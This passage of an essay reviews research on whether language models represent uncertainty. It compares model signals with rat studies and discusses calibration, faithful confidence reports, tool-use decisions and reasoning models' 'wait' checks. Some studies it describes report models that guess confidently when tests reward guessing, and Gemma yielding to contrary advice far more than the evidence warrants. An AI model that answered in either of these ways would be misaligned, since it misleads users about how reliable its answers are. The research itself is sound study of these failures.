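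Experiments with rats come closer to showing that brains use uncertainty. Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to classify mixtures of two odours, which become harder to classify as the proportions become more equal. In a later task, as described in Time, the stronger odour indicated which of two doors had a reward behind it, and the rat had to wait for the reward after choosing. Waiting takes time, so a rat should wait longer when it is more likely to have chosen correctly. The rats' waiting times predicted whether they were right.

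Lak, Costa and colleagues then temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain (*Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, 2014). The rats chose the correct door as often as before and waited as long on average, but their confidence no longer guided how long they waited. Kepecs told Medical Xpress (2014) that they often waited a long time after a wrong choice.

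This closely resembles the missing experiment on Gemma, which would remove information about error without changing how often the model abstains. Silencing a whole brain region is cruder than erasing one signal, because the region does other things too. But the rats' accuracy and average waiting time did not change, which rules out the simplest alternative explanations, such as that the rats had become confused or impatient.

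### Four criteria for a signal of uncertainty

Walker and colleagues describe four criteria that neuroscientists use, under various names, to decide whether brain activity represents something. For uncertainty about the angle of a striped pattern, they work like this:

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The activity changes with the uncertainty | It differs between clear and noisy patterns |
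| Specificity | It still does so when a related feature stays fixed | It tracks uncertainty among patterns of equal contrast |
| Invariance | It doesn't change with unrelated features | It is the same for equally uncertain patterns at different angles |
| Functionality | It affects behaviour | It influences whether the animal takes a bet |

A signal can meet each of the four tests to a greater or lesser degree, and it can meet some without the others. Walker and colleagues list one study whose results passed all four. In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues recorded rat neurons whose activity tracked confidence whichever sense the evidence came from. The activity was also related to how the rats learned from the outcome.

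Language models have signals that vary with uncertainty. For example, GPT-4o's confidence, as measured by its token probabilities, helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

It is harder to show specificity, meaning that a signal tracks uncertainty rather than something that varies with it. A brain signal that seems to track uncertainty about a striped pattern can instead be tracking the pattern's contrast. Similarly, entropy over strings is confounded by wording, since a model can phrase the same answer in several ways. Li and colleagues' probes for self-assessed ability may also have detected the wording of the prompt. The probes worked on a new type of question, which shows some invariance but doesn't establish that they detected self-assessed ability.

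Token probabilities are not very invariant either, since they can change with the wording of a question. This alone wouldn't distinguish models from brains, because Walker and colleagues consider it largely unknown whether the brain uses the same signal for uncertainty about different things. The rats' confidence neurons worked across senses, but that covers only a small part of what a person can doubt.

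The best evidence for functionality is that steering Gemma changed how often it abstained, although the steering vector may have represented a readiness to decline rather than uncertainty. Walker and colleagues observe that claims about representation are claims about causes, while most studies of brains measure correlations. Researchers can record and change any part of an open model's activity, so they could eventually know more about functionality in models than in brains.

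One useful test is harder to run on models than on brains, however. In a brain, the same picture produces slightly different activity each time, so researchers can hold the picture fixed and check whether the animal acts more cautiously when its neurons represent more uncertainty. This rules out the picture itself as the explanation. An identical prompt gives a model essentially identical activity, so researchers have to create variation, either by altering the activity directly or by letting the model write different reasoning before it answers.

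### Concentrations and numbers

The level of a chemical can vary continuously, but a digital computer can represent fine gradations too, so continuous variation alone doesn't make brains uncertain in a way that a computer can't be. Brains also use spikes, which are all or nothing, like bits. Yu and Dayan's theory represents both chemicals by numbers between 0 and 1. Raising one of these numbers by 10% made simulated rats learn a new rule faster, as a drug did with real rats.

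Ma and colleagues' theory also resembles softmax mathematically, because both make the probability of each option proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of activities. In the two-neuron example, one more spike from the left neuron doubles the odds that the object is on the left. Raising a token's score by 0.69 likewise doubles its odds against any other token. The important difference is that the neurons' probabilities are about where an object is, while softmax's are about which token comes next.

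As far as these theories go, using chemicals instead of numbers is a difference in material. Any other effects of the molecules would make it a difference in role only if they changed what an animal does when it is uncertain.

### Signals that reach many cells at once

Neuromodulators reach large parts of the brain, so one signal can change the way many neurons respond. A language model has no obvious equivalent. It runs the same stack of layers for every token, and we know of no single internal quantity that rises with uncertainty and then changes how the layers operate. Temperature rescales the scores of all possible next tokens at once, but it doesn't respond to the model's uncertainty.

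This is a difference of role, because the chemicals shift the balance between expectation and new evidence. But a model might achieve the same shift without a broadcast signal. Suppose that a model initially thinks David Fincher probably directed a film, and then reads a cast list naming someone else. If the list is nine times as likely to say this when Fincher didn't direct the film, Bayes' theorem requires the following changes:

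| Credence before the list | Credence after the list |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 |

The less certain model's top answer changes, while the more certain model still gives Fincher the highest probability. The new evidence has more effect on the first model because that model was less certain, although no signal broadcast its uncertainty. GPT-2 was found to learn from examples in a roughly Bayesian way, which suggests that a network can learn some of this balancing. That finding doesn't show how current models treat a document that contradicts what they learned.

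Attention lets a model's computation for later tokens draw on earlier ones. If a model writes that it isn't sure of a date, that remark can influence everything it writes afterwards, so it could act partly like a signal broadcast across the brain. But the remark might have no effect, whereas a chemical that reaches a neuron's receptors acts on the neuron directly. Engineers could build something closer to the biology by letting an estimate of uncertainty rescale activity throughout the network. Researchers did something similar from the outside when they steered Gemma, but they chose the strength themselves.

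### Uncertainty that changes learning

In Yu and Dayan's theory, an animal that suspects its situation has changed learns more quickly. In ordinary use, a chat model's weights don't change, however uncertain the model is. This is the clearest difference in the role uncertainty plays, because in a brain it helps determine how much the next experience will change the brain.

A model's weights do change during training, but by a different rule. With cross-entropy loss, the correction to the score of the token that came next is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gave it. In the toy distribution with tokens A, B and C, that difference is 0.33 if A comes next and 0.91 if C does. A more surprising token therefore produces a larger correction, which resembles the brief dopamine burst after an unexpected drink more than the effects of acetylcholine or noradrenaline.

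The rule also doesn't depend on why the model was uncertain. If the model gives "heads" a probability of 0.5 and the coin lands heads, the push on the score is 0.5. The push is the same if the model gives "head" a probability of 0.5 as the meaning of "kichwa" and that is right. An ideal learner would ignore one toss of a coin it knew to be fair, but would remember the translation at once. Training can separate the two cases, but only over many examples, as the pushes for the coin cancel out and those for the word add up.

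Models can partly match this by learning from their context, though what they learn lasts only for one conversation. That may be enough to meet the mark of doubt that concerns yielding to evidence, since a person can settle a doubt today and forget the answer by next week. But it would reproduce the faster learning seen in brains only if uncertainty made the model attend more to the new information. Developers could also update a model's weights while people use it, and make the size of each update depend on the model's uncertainty, so this difference between brains and models isn't permanent.

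### Where randomness enters

Brains are noisy at every stage. In a language model, the prompt essentially determines the network's calculation, and chance enters when the program draws a token.

Whether neural noise matters to this comparison depends on which theory of neural coding is right. In a population code, spikes leave the stimulus uncertain because neural activity is variable, but a noiseless machine could represent that uncertainty with a number. The noise is then a feature of the brain's material and isn't needed to represent uncertainty. In a sampling-based code, the changing activity is itself the representation, and other neurons in the same brain can respond to the spread of that activity while the animal is still deciding.

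Sampling several answers from a model resembles such a code, but each answer usually comes from a separate run. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the researchers could see the disagreement, but no run had access to the other answers. This is a difference in role, because the disagreement couldn't make the model hesitate. A simple program could remove the difference by collecting the answers and showing them to the model before it replied.

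In a long answer, a random choice early in the chain of reasoning can also alter everything after it. If the model writes out two attempts within one reply, it can compare them.

A brain has to account for errors caused by its own noise, and most of this noise has no counterpart in a model. But Walker and colleagues also count limits and mistakes in processing as internal sources of uncertainty, and models have many of these. A model may have all the information it needs for a multiplication and still get the answer wrong, so its uncertainty would be incomplete if it reflected only gaps in its information.

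### What remains after the task

The effects of neuromodulators can last for minutes or longer, and the changes they encourage in the connections between neurons can last much longer. An animal's state after one task can therefore affect how it approaches the next. A language model's state depends on its context, so an open question can persist through a long conversation but normally doesn't carry over to a new one.

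Part of this difference is irrelevant to doubt. Someone on edge after a difficult exam may be more hesitant about unrelated things, but this leftover arousal isn't about any particular claim, so by the first mark of doubt it is closer to a mood. Yu and Dayan's theory also doesn't rely on chemicals alone to preserve information. It assigns two further quantities, which colour matters and how long it has mattered, to working memory in the prefrontal cortex. A model's context can hold information of that kind.

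The remaining difference is in the role uncertainty plays. A person who has given three wrong birthdays in an afternoon may be more careful the next morning, even if nobody mentions the mistakes. Nothing would make DeepSeek-V3 more careful unless a developer trained it on the mistakes or the program running it saved a record of them. For that record to replace the animal's lasting state, the program would have to include it in the model's input when a similar question came up, and the model would have to become more cautious because of it.

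## Whether a model's uncertainty makes it check and revise

A record of past mistakes would help DeepSeek-V3 only if it made the model look up the next birthday instead of inventing one. The fourth mark of doubt is that it prompts checking, which Peirce considered essential, and yields to evidence. A model can fail by checking too little or too much, and by ignoring good evidence or giving in to an objection that contains none.

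### Second thoughts in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. They often write remarks such as "Wait, is that correct?" and then go back over a step. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines what prompts this rechecking and whether it helps.

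They collected attempts by ten Qwen and DeepSeek models at 600 competition maths problems, with eight attempts per problem. GPT-5 picked out the attempts that began wrongly, changed course and reached the right answer, then sorted these corrections by what triggered them. Some followed a visible error, such as a negative angle, while others followed only an expression of suspicion, such as "let me double-check".

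| Model | Type | After a visible error | From suspicion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Ordinary | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Ordinary | 19 | 3 (14%) |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Ordinary | 23 | 2 (8%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary | 35 | 9 (20%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary | 8 | 2 (20%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 576 | 179 (24%) |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 484 | 138 (22%) |
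| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Reasoning | 475 | 256 (35%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | Reasoning | 471 | 209 (31%) |

The ordinary models almost never corrected themselves. In the reasoning models, suspicion alone led to a successful correction in roughly 3% to 5% of attempts, assuming 4,800 attempts per model.

These figures leave out suspicions that changed nothing or turned a right answer wrong. The researchers also took 80 answers containing a suspicion from each reasoning model and had GPT-5 judge whether there was already an error in the working when the suspicion appeared. GPT-5 found one in 37% of cases for the smaller DeepSeek model, 24% for the larger one, 21% for Qwen3-8B and 16% for Qwen3-14B. Overall, about three-quarters of the suspicions were unfounded.

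A signal with many false alarms can still track error. To find out whether this one does, we would need to know how often the model's working was wrong when it voiced no suspicion. If the figure were 5%, the suspicions would be informative, but if it were also about 24%, they would be no better than random. Some indirect evidence suggests that they track difficulty. On one set of hard problems, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote "wait" 75% more often than one with 14 billion, and "perhaps" 235% more often. But the smaller model's answers were also longer, which would raise both counts anyway.

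### Whether "wait" changes the outcome

Kim and colleagues tested whether phrases of doubt help a model correct its mistakes. They took failed attempts by two Qwen base models, cut each one off partway through and let the model continue. In some runs they first inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." The phrases contained no information about what was wrong, but inserting them led the models to correct about 15% of the failed attempts. Without a phrase, a model that resumed 90% of the way through almost never recovered.

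So the phrases can change the outcome. But every attempt in this test was wrong, so the inserted doubt was always justified. We would need the same test on successful attempts to know how often it does harm. The researchers also chose where to insert the phrases, so the test doesn't show what causes a model to express doubt.

Removing the phrases made the models perform worse. When the researchers blocked nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", performance fell by around 10%, although the models sometimes wrote "hold on" instead. The researchers then retrained five models on 800 correct solutions that the models themselves had written when told not to express doubt. The larger DeepSeek model's score on 30 competition problems fell from 80% to 43%. The retraining itself may have caused some of this drop. A comparison with models retrained on 800 of their ordinary solutions would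 separate the effect of retraining from the effect of removing expressions of doubt.

Attention gives later tokens access to the network's internal activity at earlier ones, so a model's internal uncertainty could influence its later text without being put into words. Kim and colleagues therefore go too far when they explain these results by arguing that the model must put its uncertainty into words first. A more modest explanation is that "wait" makes a check likely to follow because a check usually follows it in the model's training text.

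### When a model looks things up

A model that can't settle a question by thinking may be able to use a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models use tools when they need them. Different models need tools for different questions, so the researchers first had each model answer every question ten times without a tool. If a model got a question wrong even once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions.

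By this standard, the models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The published counts also show how much difference need made. These are the shares of questions on which each model called the tool:

| Model | Arithmetic: needed | Arithmetic: not needed | Facts: needed | Facts: not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
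| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model called the tool more often on questions that needed it than on questions that didn't. But most of the differences were modest, and in seven of the eight cases the model answered without a tool on more than half of the questions that needed one.

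Cheng and colleagues also trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed the tool. In the two models they traced in detail, most of the wrong choices occurred where the probe was right but the model acted otherwise, which they call a gap between knowing and doing. When they forced or blocked tool calls according to the probe, Qwen3-8B's wrong choices fell from 42% to 9% on arithmetic and from 30% to 20% on factual questions.

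It may be too strong to say the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong. Arithmetic problems with longer numbers are harder, so a probe could do well by detecting length. The researchers note that the signal was weaker for factual questions, whose wording gives little indication of their difficulty. They trained the probe on the model's record of mistakes, so the probe may have learned that long multiplications tend to go wrong even if the model never did.

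*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger signal in six models. The tasks ranged from naming the capital of France to answering questions about invented events. A probe given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. Yet Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers then began each reply with a sentence that depended on the probe's result, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

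Asking the models to reason about their need for a tool worked much less well. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. The model may only have been unable to carry out its plan, so this failure may be weaker evidence against doubt than it would be in a person who said she would look something up and never did.

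A model may also make its choice before it writes out its deliberation. Before two reasoning models had written any reasoning, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could usually predict whether the models would call a tool. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Steering the models towards or away from a call changed between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. The model replied that it couldn't play music, but when steered towards a call, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

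The steering vector in that study separated calls from non-calls, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty led to the calls. It does suggest that apparent hesitation in the reasoning is poor evidence that the outcome was still undecided.

### Asking the user

Some uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the question. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014, and the natural response is to ask which one the user means. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, put 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so in only about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions. They sought it even less often when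 given relevant passages.

The contrast is striking, but many of the models also labelled clear questions ambiguous. A model that labels most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones even if it can't tell them from clear ones. The models are also old by 2026 standards.

### Uncertainty that engineers connect to a search

When a model's uncertainty doesn't make it check its answer, engineers can build a system that does. In *TAPS* (2025), a program calls a tool if the probability of the model's preferred output is too low. This measure of uncertainty correlated at about −0.45 with the model's performance on the task, so it is a useful but rough guide. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar system that searches when confidence in a direct answer falls below a threshold. It also reports that an agent's confidence that it needs a tool can be too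 high while its confidence in its final answer is too low, or the reverse, so a single correction can't fix both.

According to Rosa, the network in such a system is not itself uncertain, but the larger system may be, because it responds to low confidence by seeking information. Developers can also try to train this response into the network. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes such training as more advanced than using an external threshold, and *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes rewards that depend on the model's certainty. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which training a model to call tools only when its confidence was low reduced calls by about half. So the weak connection that Cheng and colleagues found is probably due to how the models they tested were trained, not to a limit on what language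 models can do.

### Whether confidence follows evidence

Bayesian theories of confirmation say how confidence should respond once evidence arrives. Evidence for a claim should raise confidence in it, evidence against it should lower confidence, and irrelevant information should leave confidence unchanged. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on these rules by adding different kinds of passage to questions. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

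| Passage | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 73% |
| Good evidence | 0.99 | 92% |
| Good evidence plus statements that contradict it | 0.98 | 91% |
| Right answer for a bad reason, such as a vague memory | 0.90 | 88% |
| Evidence for a wrong answer | 0.88 | 68% |
| Irrelevant text | 0.86 | 70% |

Good evidence raised confidence, as it should. Stated confidence was also higher when the evidence seemed stronger, such as when it came from a reputable source rather than an anonymous post. But irrelevant text lowered GPT-4o's confidence slightly more than misleading evidence did, and a passage that contradicted itself left the model almost as confident as a consistent one did. GPT-3.5 did worse on school maths problems, where misleading working raised its confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

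The test is flawed when the evidence supports a wrong answer, because the researchers measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer could change. Suppose a model thinks that animal cells get their energy from mitochondria, reads a passage that says chloroplasts, and switches to chloroplasts with a confidence of 0.8. Its confidence in mitochondria must have fallen sharply, as Bayes' theorem might require, but the average doesn't show this. Researchers have to track confidence in the original answer to test the rule properly.

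### Holding on and giving way

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the probability of each option, rescaled to match accuracy. Each model then received advice, supposedly from another language model of known accuracy, and chose again. In half of the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

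Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When advice contradicted its first answer, it switched 39% of the time if it could see the answer and 85% of the time if it couldn't. Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence by 0.21, although the answer contained no new information. In an easier task, where it had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own, and it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it saw.

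Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. Suppose it is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence in b should become:

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.63

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take its confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, so it would switch to a. Supporting advice moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

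The clearest failure involved an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance when there are two options. When this advice contradicted Gemma's hidden first answer, Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence had been below about 77%. Some of this switching would have happened anyway, because the program drew answers at random. GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies.

In these experiments, being surer of its first answer made a model less likely to change it, which is part of how doubt works. But Gemma also responded heavily to the mere fact of an objection, while a reasonable doubter responds to the objection's quality. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" may therefore show more about how readily it gives way than about how uncertain it is.

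### Contrary evidence in scientific work

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied longer tasks, such as working out which ions a solution contains. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science. Claude then labelled the steps in the records with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and update. In 68% of the records, the system gathered a result and carried on without using it. It never updated a belief in 71%, and it revised one because evidence had refuted it in only 26%.

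These numbers may overstate the problem, because a system that starts with the right hypothesis has nothing to revise, and some of the tasks only required it to follow a known procedure. A fairer measure would be the share of refuted hypotheses that the system gave up. The systems ignored evidence in 82% of the procedural tasks and 60% of those that required them to test hypotheses, which suggests that they adapted their reasoning to the task somewhat, although the researchers conclude that they don't. Still, 60% is high for tasks that depend on evidence.

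The researchers tried to fix the problem by giving the systems the opening steps of earlier successful runs, but on the harder tasks this didn't help until the steps covered nearly the whole solution.

### The reward for guessing

Kalai and colleagues' point that most tests reward guessing offers one reason why a model might be uncertain and answer anyway. The incentive changes if a wrong answer loses k points, while a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model whose chance of being right is c should then answer only if:

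c > k / (1 + k)

If a model loses 3 points for a mistake, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If there is no penalty for mistakes, it could represent its uncertainty perfectly and still never admit ignorance.

This incentive explains some of the findings better than others. A clarifying question gets no credit in a test that marks only the first reply, which may be why the models almost never asked one. But looking up an answer usually makes it more likely to be right, so even a test that counts only right answers rewards a model for searching. For the same reason, scoring can't explain why Llama-3.2-3B failed to use a calculator, unless it seldom had access to one in training.

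The obvious remedy is to penalise mistakes during training. Kumaran and colleagues came close to testing this in their 2026 experiment on abstention, but they varied the required confidence only through the instructions. To test the remedy, developers would have to train two copies of a model on the same questions, penalise mistakes in only one, and check whether that copy declined the questions it would have got wrong or just declined more questions overall.

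### Imitation or control

A sceptic can say that all of this is imitation. People write "wait, is that right?" when they work through problems, and models reproduce it. Research by Kim, Luo and colleagues gives this view some support. They retrained base models on 800 worked solutions that used "wait" an average of 77 times each. Some of the models then scored up to 2.6 times as high on hard problems, while others got worse. Like the solutions, the retrained models used "wait" more often than "perhaps". The researchers conclude that voicing uncertainty is a linguistic habit a model can pick up quickly.

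But the fact that a phrase was learned by imitation doesn't show what later triggers it. Children also learn to say "I'm not sure" from other people, and then say it when they aren't sure. The sceptic needs the stronger claim that models express doubt and check their work where human writers would, whether or not the models are likely to be wrong.

To test whether uncertainty makes a model check, researchers could invent 2,000 people and train two copies of the model on each person's job and home town, so that every name was equally familiar. Each copy would also learn the birthdays of a different, randomly chosen half. The researchers would then give both copies a search tool and ask for all the birthdays. Neither the wording of the questions nor any human habit of doubt would distinguish the two halves. If each copy searched mainly for the birthdays it hadn't learned, its own lack of knowledge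 would be prompting the searches.

A second stage could test whether an internal signal of uncertainty was responsible. The researchers would compute a steering vector from the difference between known and unknown birthdays, using activity recorded when no search tool was available so that the vector would be less likely to include a readiness to search. If adding the vector made a model look up birthdays it knew, and removing it made the model guess birthdays it didn't know, the signal would be influencing whether the model checks, which is part of what doubt does. The comparison by Cheng and colleagues goes some way towards the first stage, because it defines need separately for each model. But their questions differed in difficulty, so a model could have learned to use a calculator for long numbers without estimating its own chance of error.

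### After the reply ends

People can leave a question open for days and return to it when something reminds them. A chat model can keep a question open only through the text of the conversation, and that text usually contains an answer. Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident, so an unsupported guess left in a conversation may keep a model from reconsidering a question it should have left open.

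Developers can also store a model's uncertainty. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a program that keeps a model's claims across conversations, each with its source and a confidence score. If a user disputes a stored claim, the program accepts the correction when the score is below 0.75 or a document supports the user. In a test with a very small Qwen model and 60 facts, it accepted 44% of true corrections to stored claims and 15% of false ones. The result depended on how the program measured confidence. Token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones 41% of the time, which is worse than chance, while agreement among repeated answers did so 66% of the time.

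A store like this can preserve a doubt about a claim. But because each entry has a subject, an attribute and a value, there is no obvious place for a question with no candidate answer, like Maria's about the largest planet.

Agents that run for hours could come closer to keeping a question open. The program around the model adds each new result to the text and runs the model again, so an unanswered question on a task list could lead to a search much later, without a reminder from the user. But the scientific systems already worked in such a loop and often ignored results in the text, so keeping a question there is not enough. A good test would be to let an agent fail to find a birthday, give it other work, and then include the date in a document it reads for another purpose. A person who still wondered about the birthday would probably notice the date. If the agent went back and filled it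 in without a prompt, the question would have stayed open in a way that affected what the agent did.

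## Whether a model can tell that it may be wrong

On Moon's account, to doubt that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July is to believe that he might not have been. An agent that went back and filled in a missing birthday would be acting on an open question, but it could do so without representing that its earlier guess might be false, and so without doubting that guess in Moon's sense.

Testing models for this mark of doubt requires separating three things that often occur together in people. The first is a state that varies with the model's chance of error, such as the spread of its probabilities over the possible dates. The second is a representation of that state, meaning further activity that stands for "this date may be wrong" and that the rest of the network can use. The third is a report, such as "I'm not sure", that the model gives because of that representation. A sick child's temperature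 is high whether or not anyone measures it, and a thermometer reading represents it. The child may say she has a fever because of the reading or because she wants to stay at home.

Moon's definition of doubt requires only a representation about the claim. Robert Flint's stricter definition also requires doubters to assess their own evidence. Neither definition requires doubters to report their doubt, though researchers usually look at reports first.

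### Faithfulness and calibration

Calibration compares the confidence a model states with how often it is right. Faithfulness compares it with the model's internal confidence. Here are two invented models that each get 60% of their answers right:

| | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated but unfaithful | 0.9 on half the questions, 0.3 on the rest | 60% every time | 60% |
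| Faithful but miscalibrated | 0.9 every time | 90% every time | 60% |

The calibrated model's statements don't show a difference inside it. The faithful model's statements match its internal confidence, but that confidence is too high. Faithfulness matters more to the question of doubt, because a badly misjudged doubt, like the juror's, is still a doubt.

Faithfulness is harder to measure because researchers can't observe a model's internal confidence directly. They usually estimate it from how often the model's repeated answers agree, although this method treats a model that consistently makes the same mistake as fully confident.

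### What readers can infer

People who use a chatbot normally see only its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge from that text whether an answer is right. Their 301 participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

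The models' token probabilities gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models therefore had information about their errors that their explanations didn't convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Participants' confidence rose and fell with the wording. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's token probability, participants judged the answers more accurately. But the researchers did the matching, so this doesn't show that a model can do it.

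A model's statement of doubt may reveal little, because a model can produce both the doubt and a reason for it when told to sound unsure. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure, it correctly answered that they have the same velocity, but added that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. It explained the same answer without this caveat when told to sound sure.

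### Training a model to rate its answers

Models can learn to state their confidence more accurately. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked GPT-4.1-mini each training question several times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They converted that share into the accuracy that usually went with it, then trained the model to state that accuracy as its confidence.

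Before training, the model mostly stated confidence values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, whatever the question. The table shows what changed. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. The last three tests cover subjects that were not in the training data.

| Test | Discrimination before | After | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
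| Academic subjects | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| School maths | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The model's answers were no more accurate after training, so the improvement in separating right answers from wrong ones came from its ratings. The gains were smaller in new subjects, and calibration got worse on the questions about misconceptions.

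The researchers also trained a version to report how often its answers agreed, without converting that figure into accuracy. On school maths, this version told right answers from wrong ones about as well as the other (0.79 against 0.76), but its calibration error was 0.37 instead of 0.04. The two versions resemble the invented models above. If agreement is a fair measure of internal confidence, the raw version learned to report an overconfident state faithfully, and the converted version learned to correct that state before reporting it. The correction came from the researchers' record of right and wrong answers, so the better calibration doesn't show better self-knowledge.

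If training had connected the models' reports to a single internal estimate, that training should also have helped with other tasks that need the same estimate. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by asking the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on either task, comparing two questions or rating confidence on one at a time, didn't improve the other. Training on both improved both in GPT-4.1-mini but made a Llama model worse at comparing. The researchers conclude that the models learned two separate routines.

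Another possible explanation is that the model had to choose between the two questions before answering either, whereas it gave a single rating alongside an answer. If its best evidence about an answer appears only once the answer exists, it couldn't have used that evidence in the comparison task.

### Rewarding faithful reports

Another approach trains for faithfulness directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models attach a confidence score to every sentence they wrote. A score counted as faithful if it was close to the model's internal confidence, which the researchers estimated from agreement between sampled answers. The training rewarded faithful scores, correct answers and calibration.

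They added a further step. The model also had to predict what share of its scores were faithful, and the researchers graded the prediction:

grade = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Suppose three of four scores are faithful. A model that predicts 75% gets a grade of 1, and one that predicts 25% gets 0.75. When an answer was more faithful than the model's other attempts at the same question, the training multiplied its advantage in faithfulness by 1 plus the grade, or 2 and 1.75 in these two cases. Answers that the model had judged accurately therefore had more influence on what it learned.

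The researchers trained the models on 2,000 general knowledge questions and tested them on ten sets of questions, including maths. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1:

| Model | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the added step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to make their statements more faithful. With the added step, Llama's reports were more faithful than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but its internal confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right, with a Brier score of 0.26 against 0.20.

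These gains are large, and they carried over from trivia to maths, so the models can't have learned only which trivia topics make their answers vary. But they may have learned a more general rule, such as that their answers vary more on obscure or complicated questions. A person could learn the same rule by studying the models' answers. Liu and colleagues warn that better self-assessment of this kind is not the same as broad metacognitive awareness.

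### Where a stated confidence comes from

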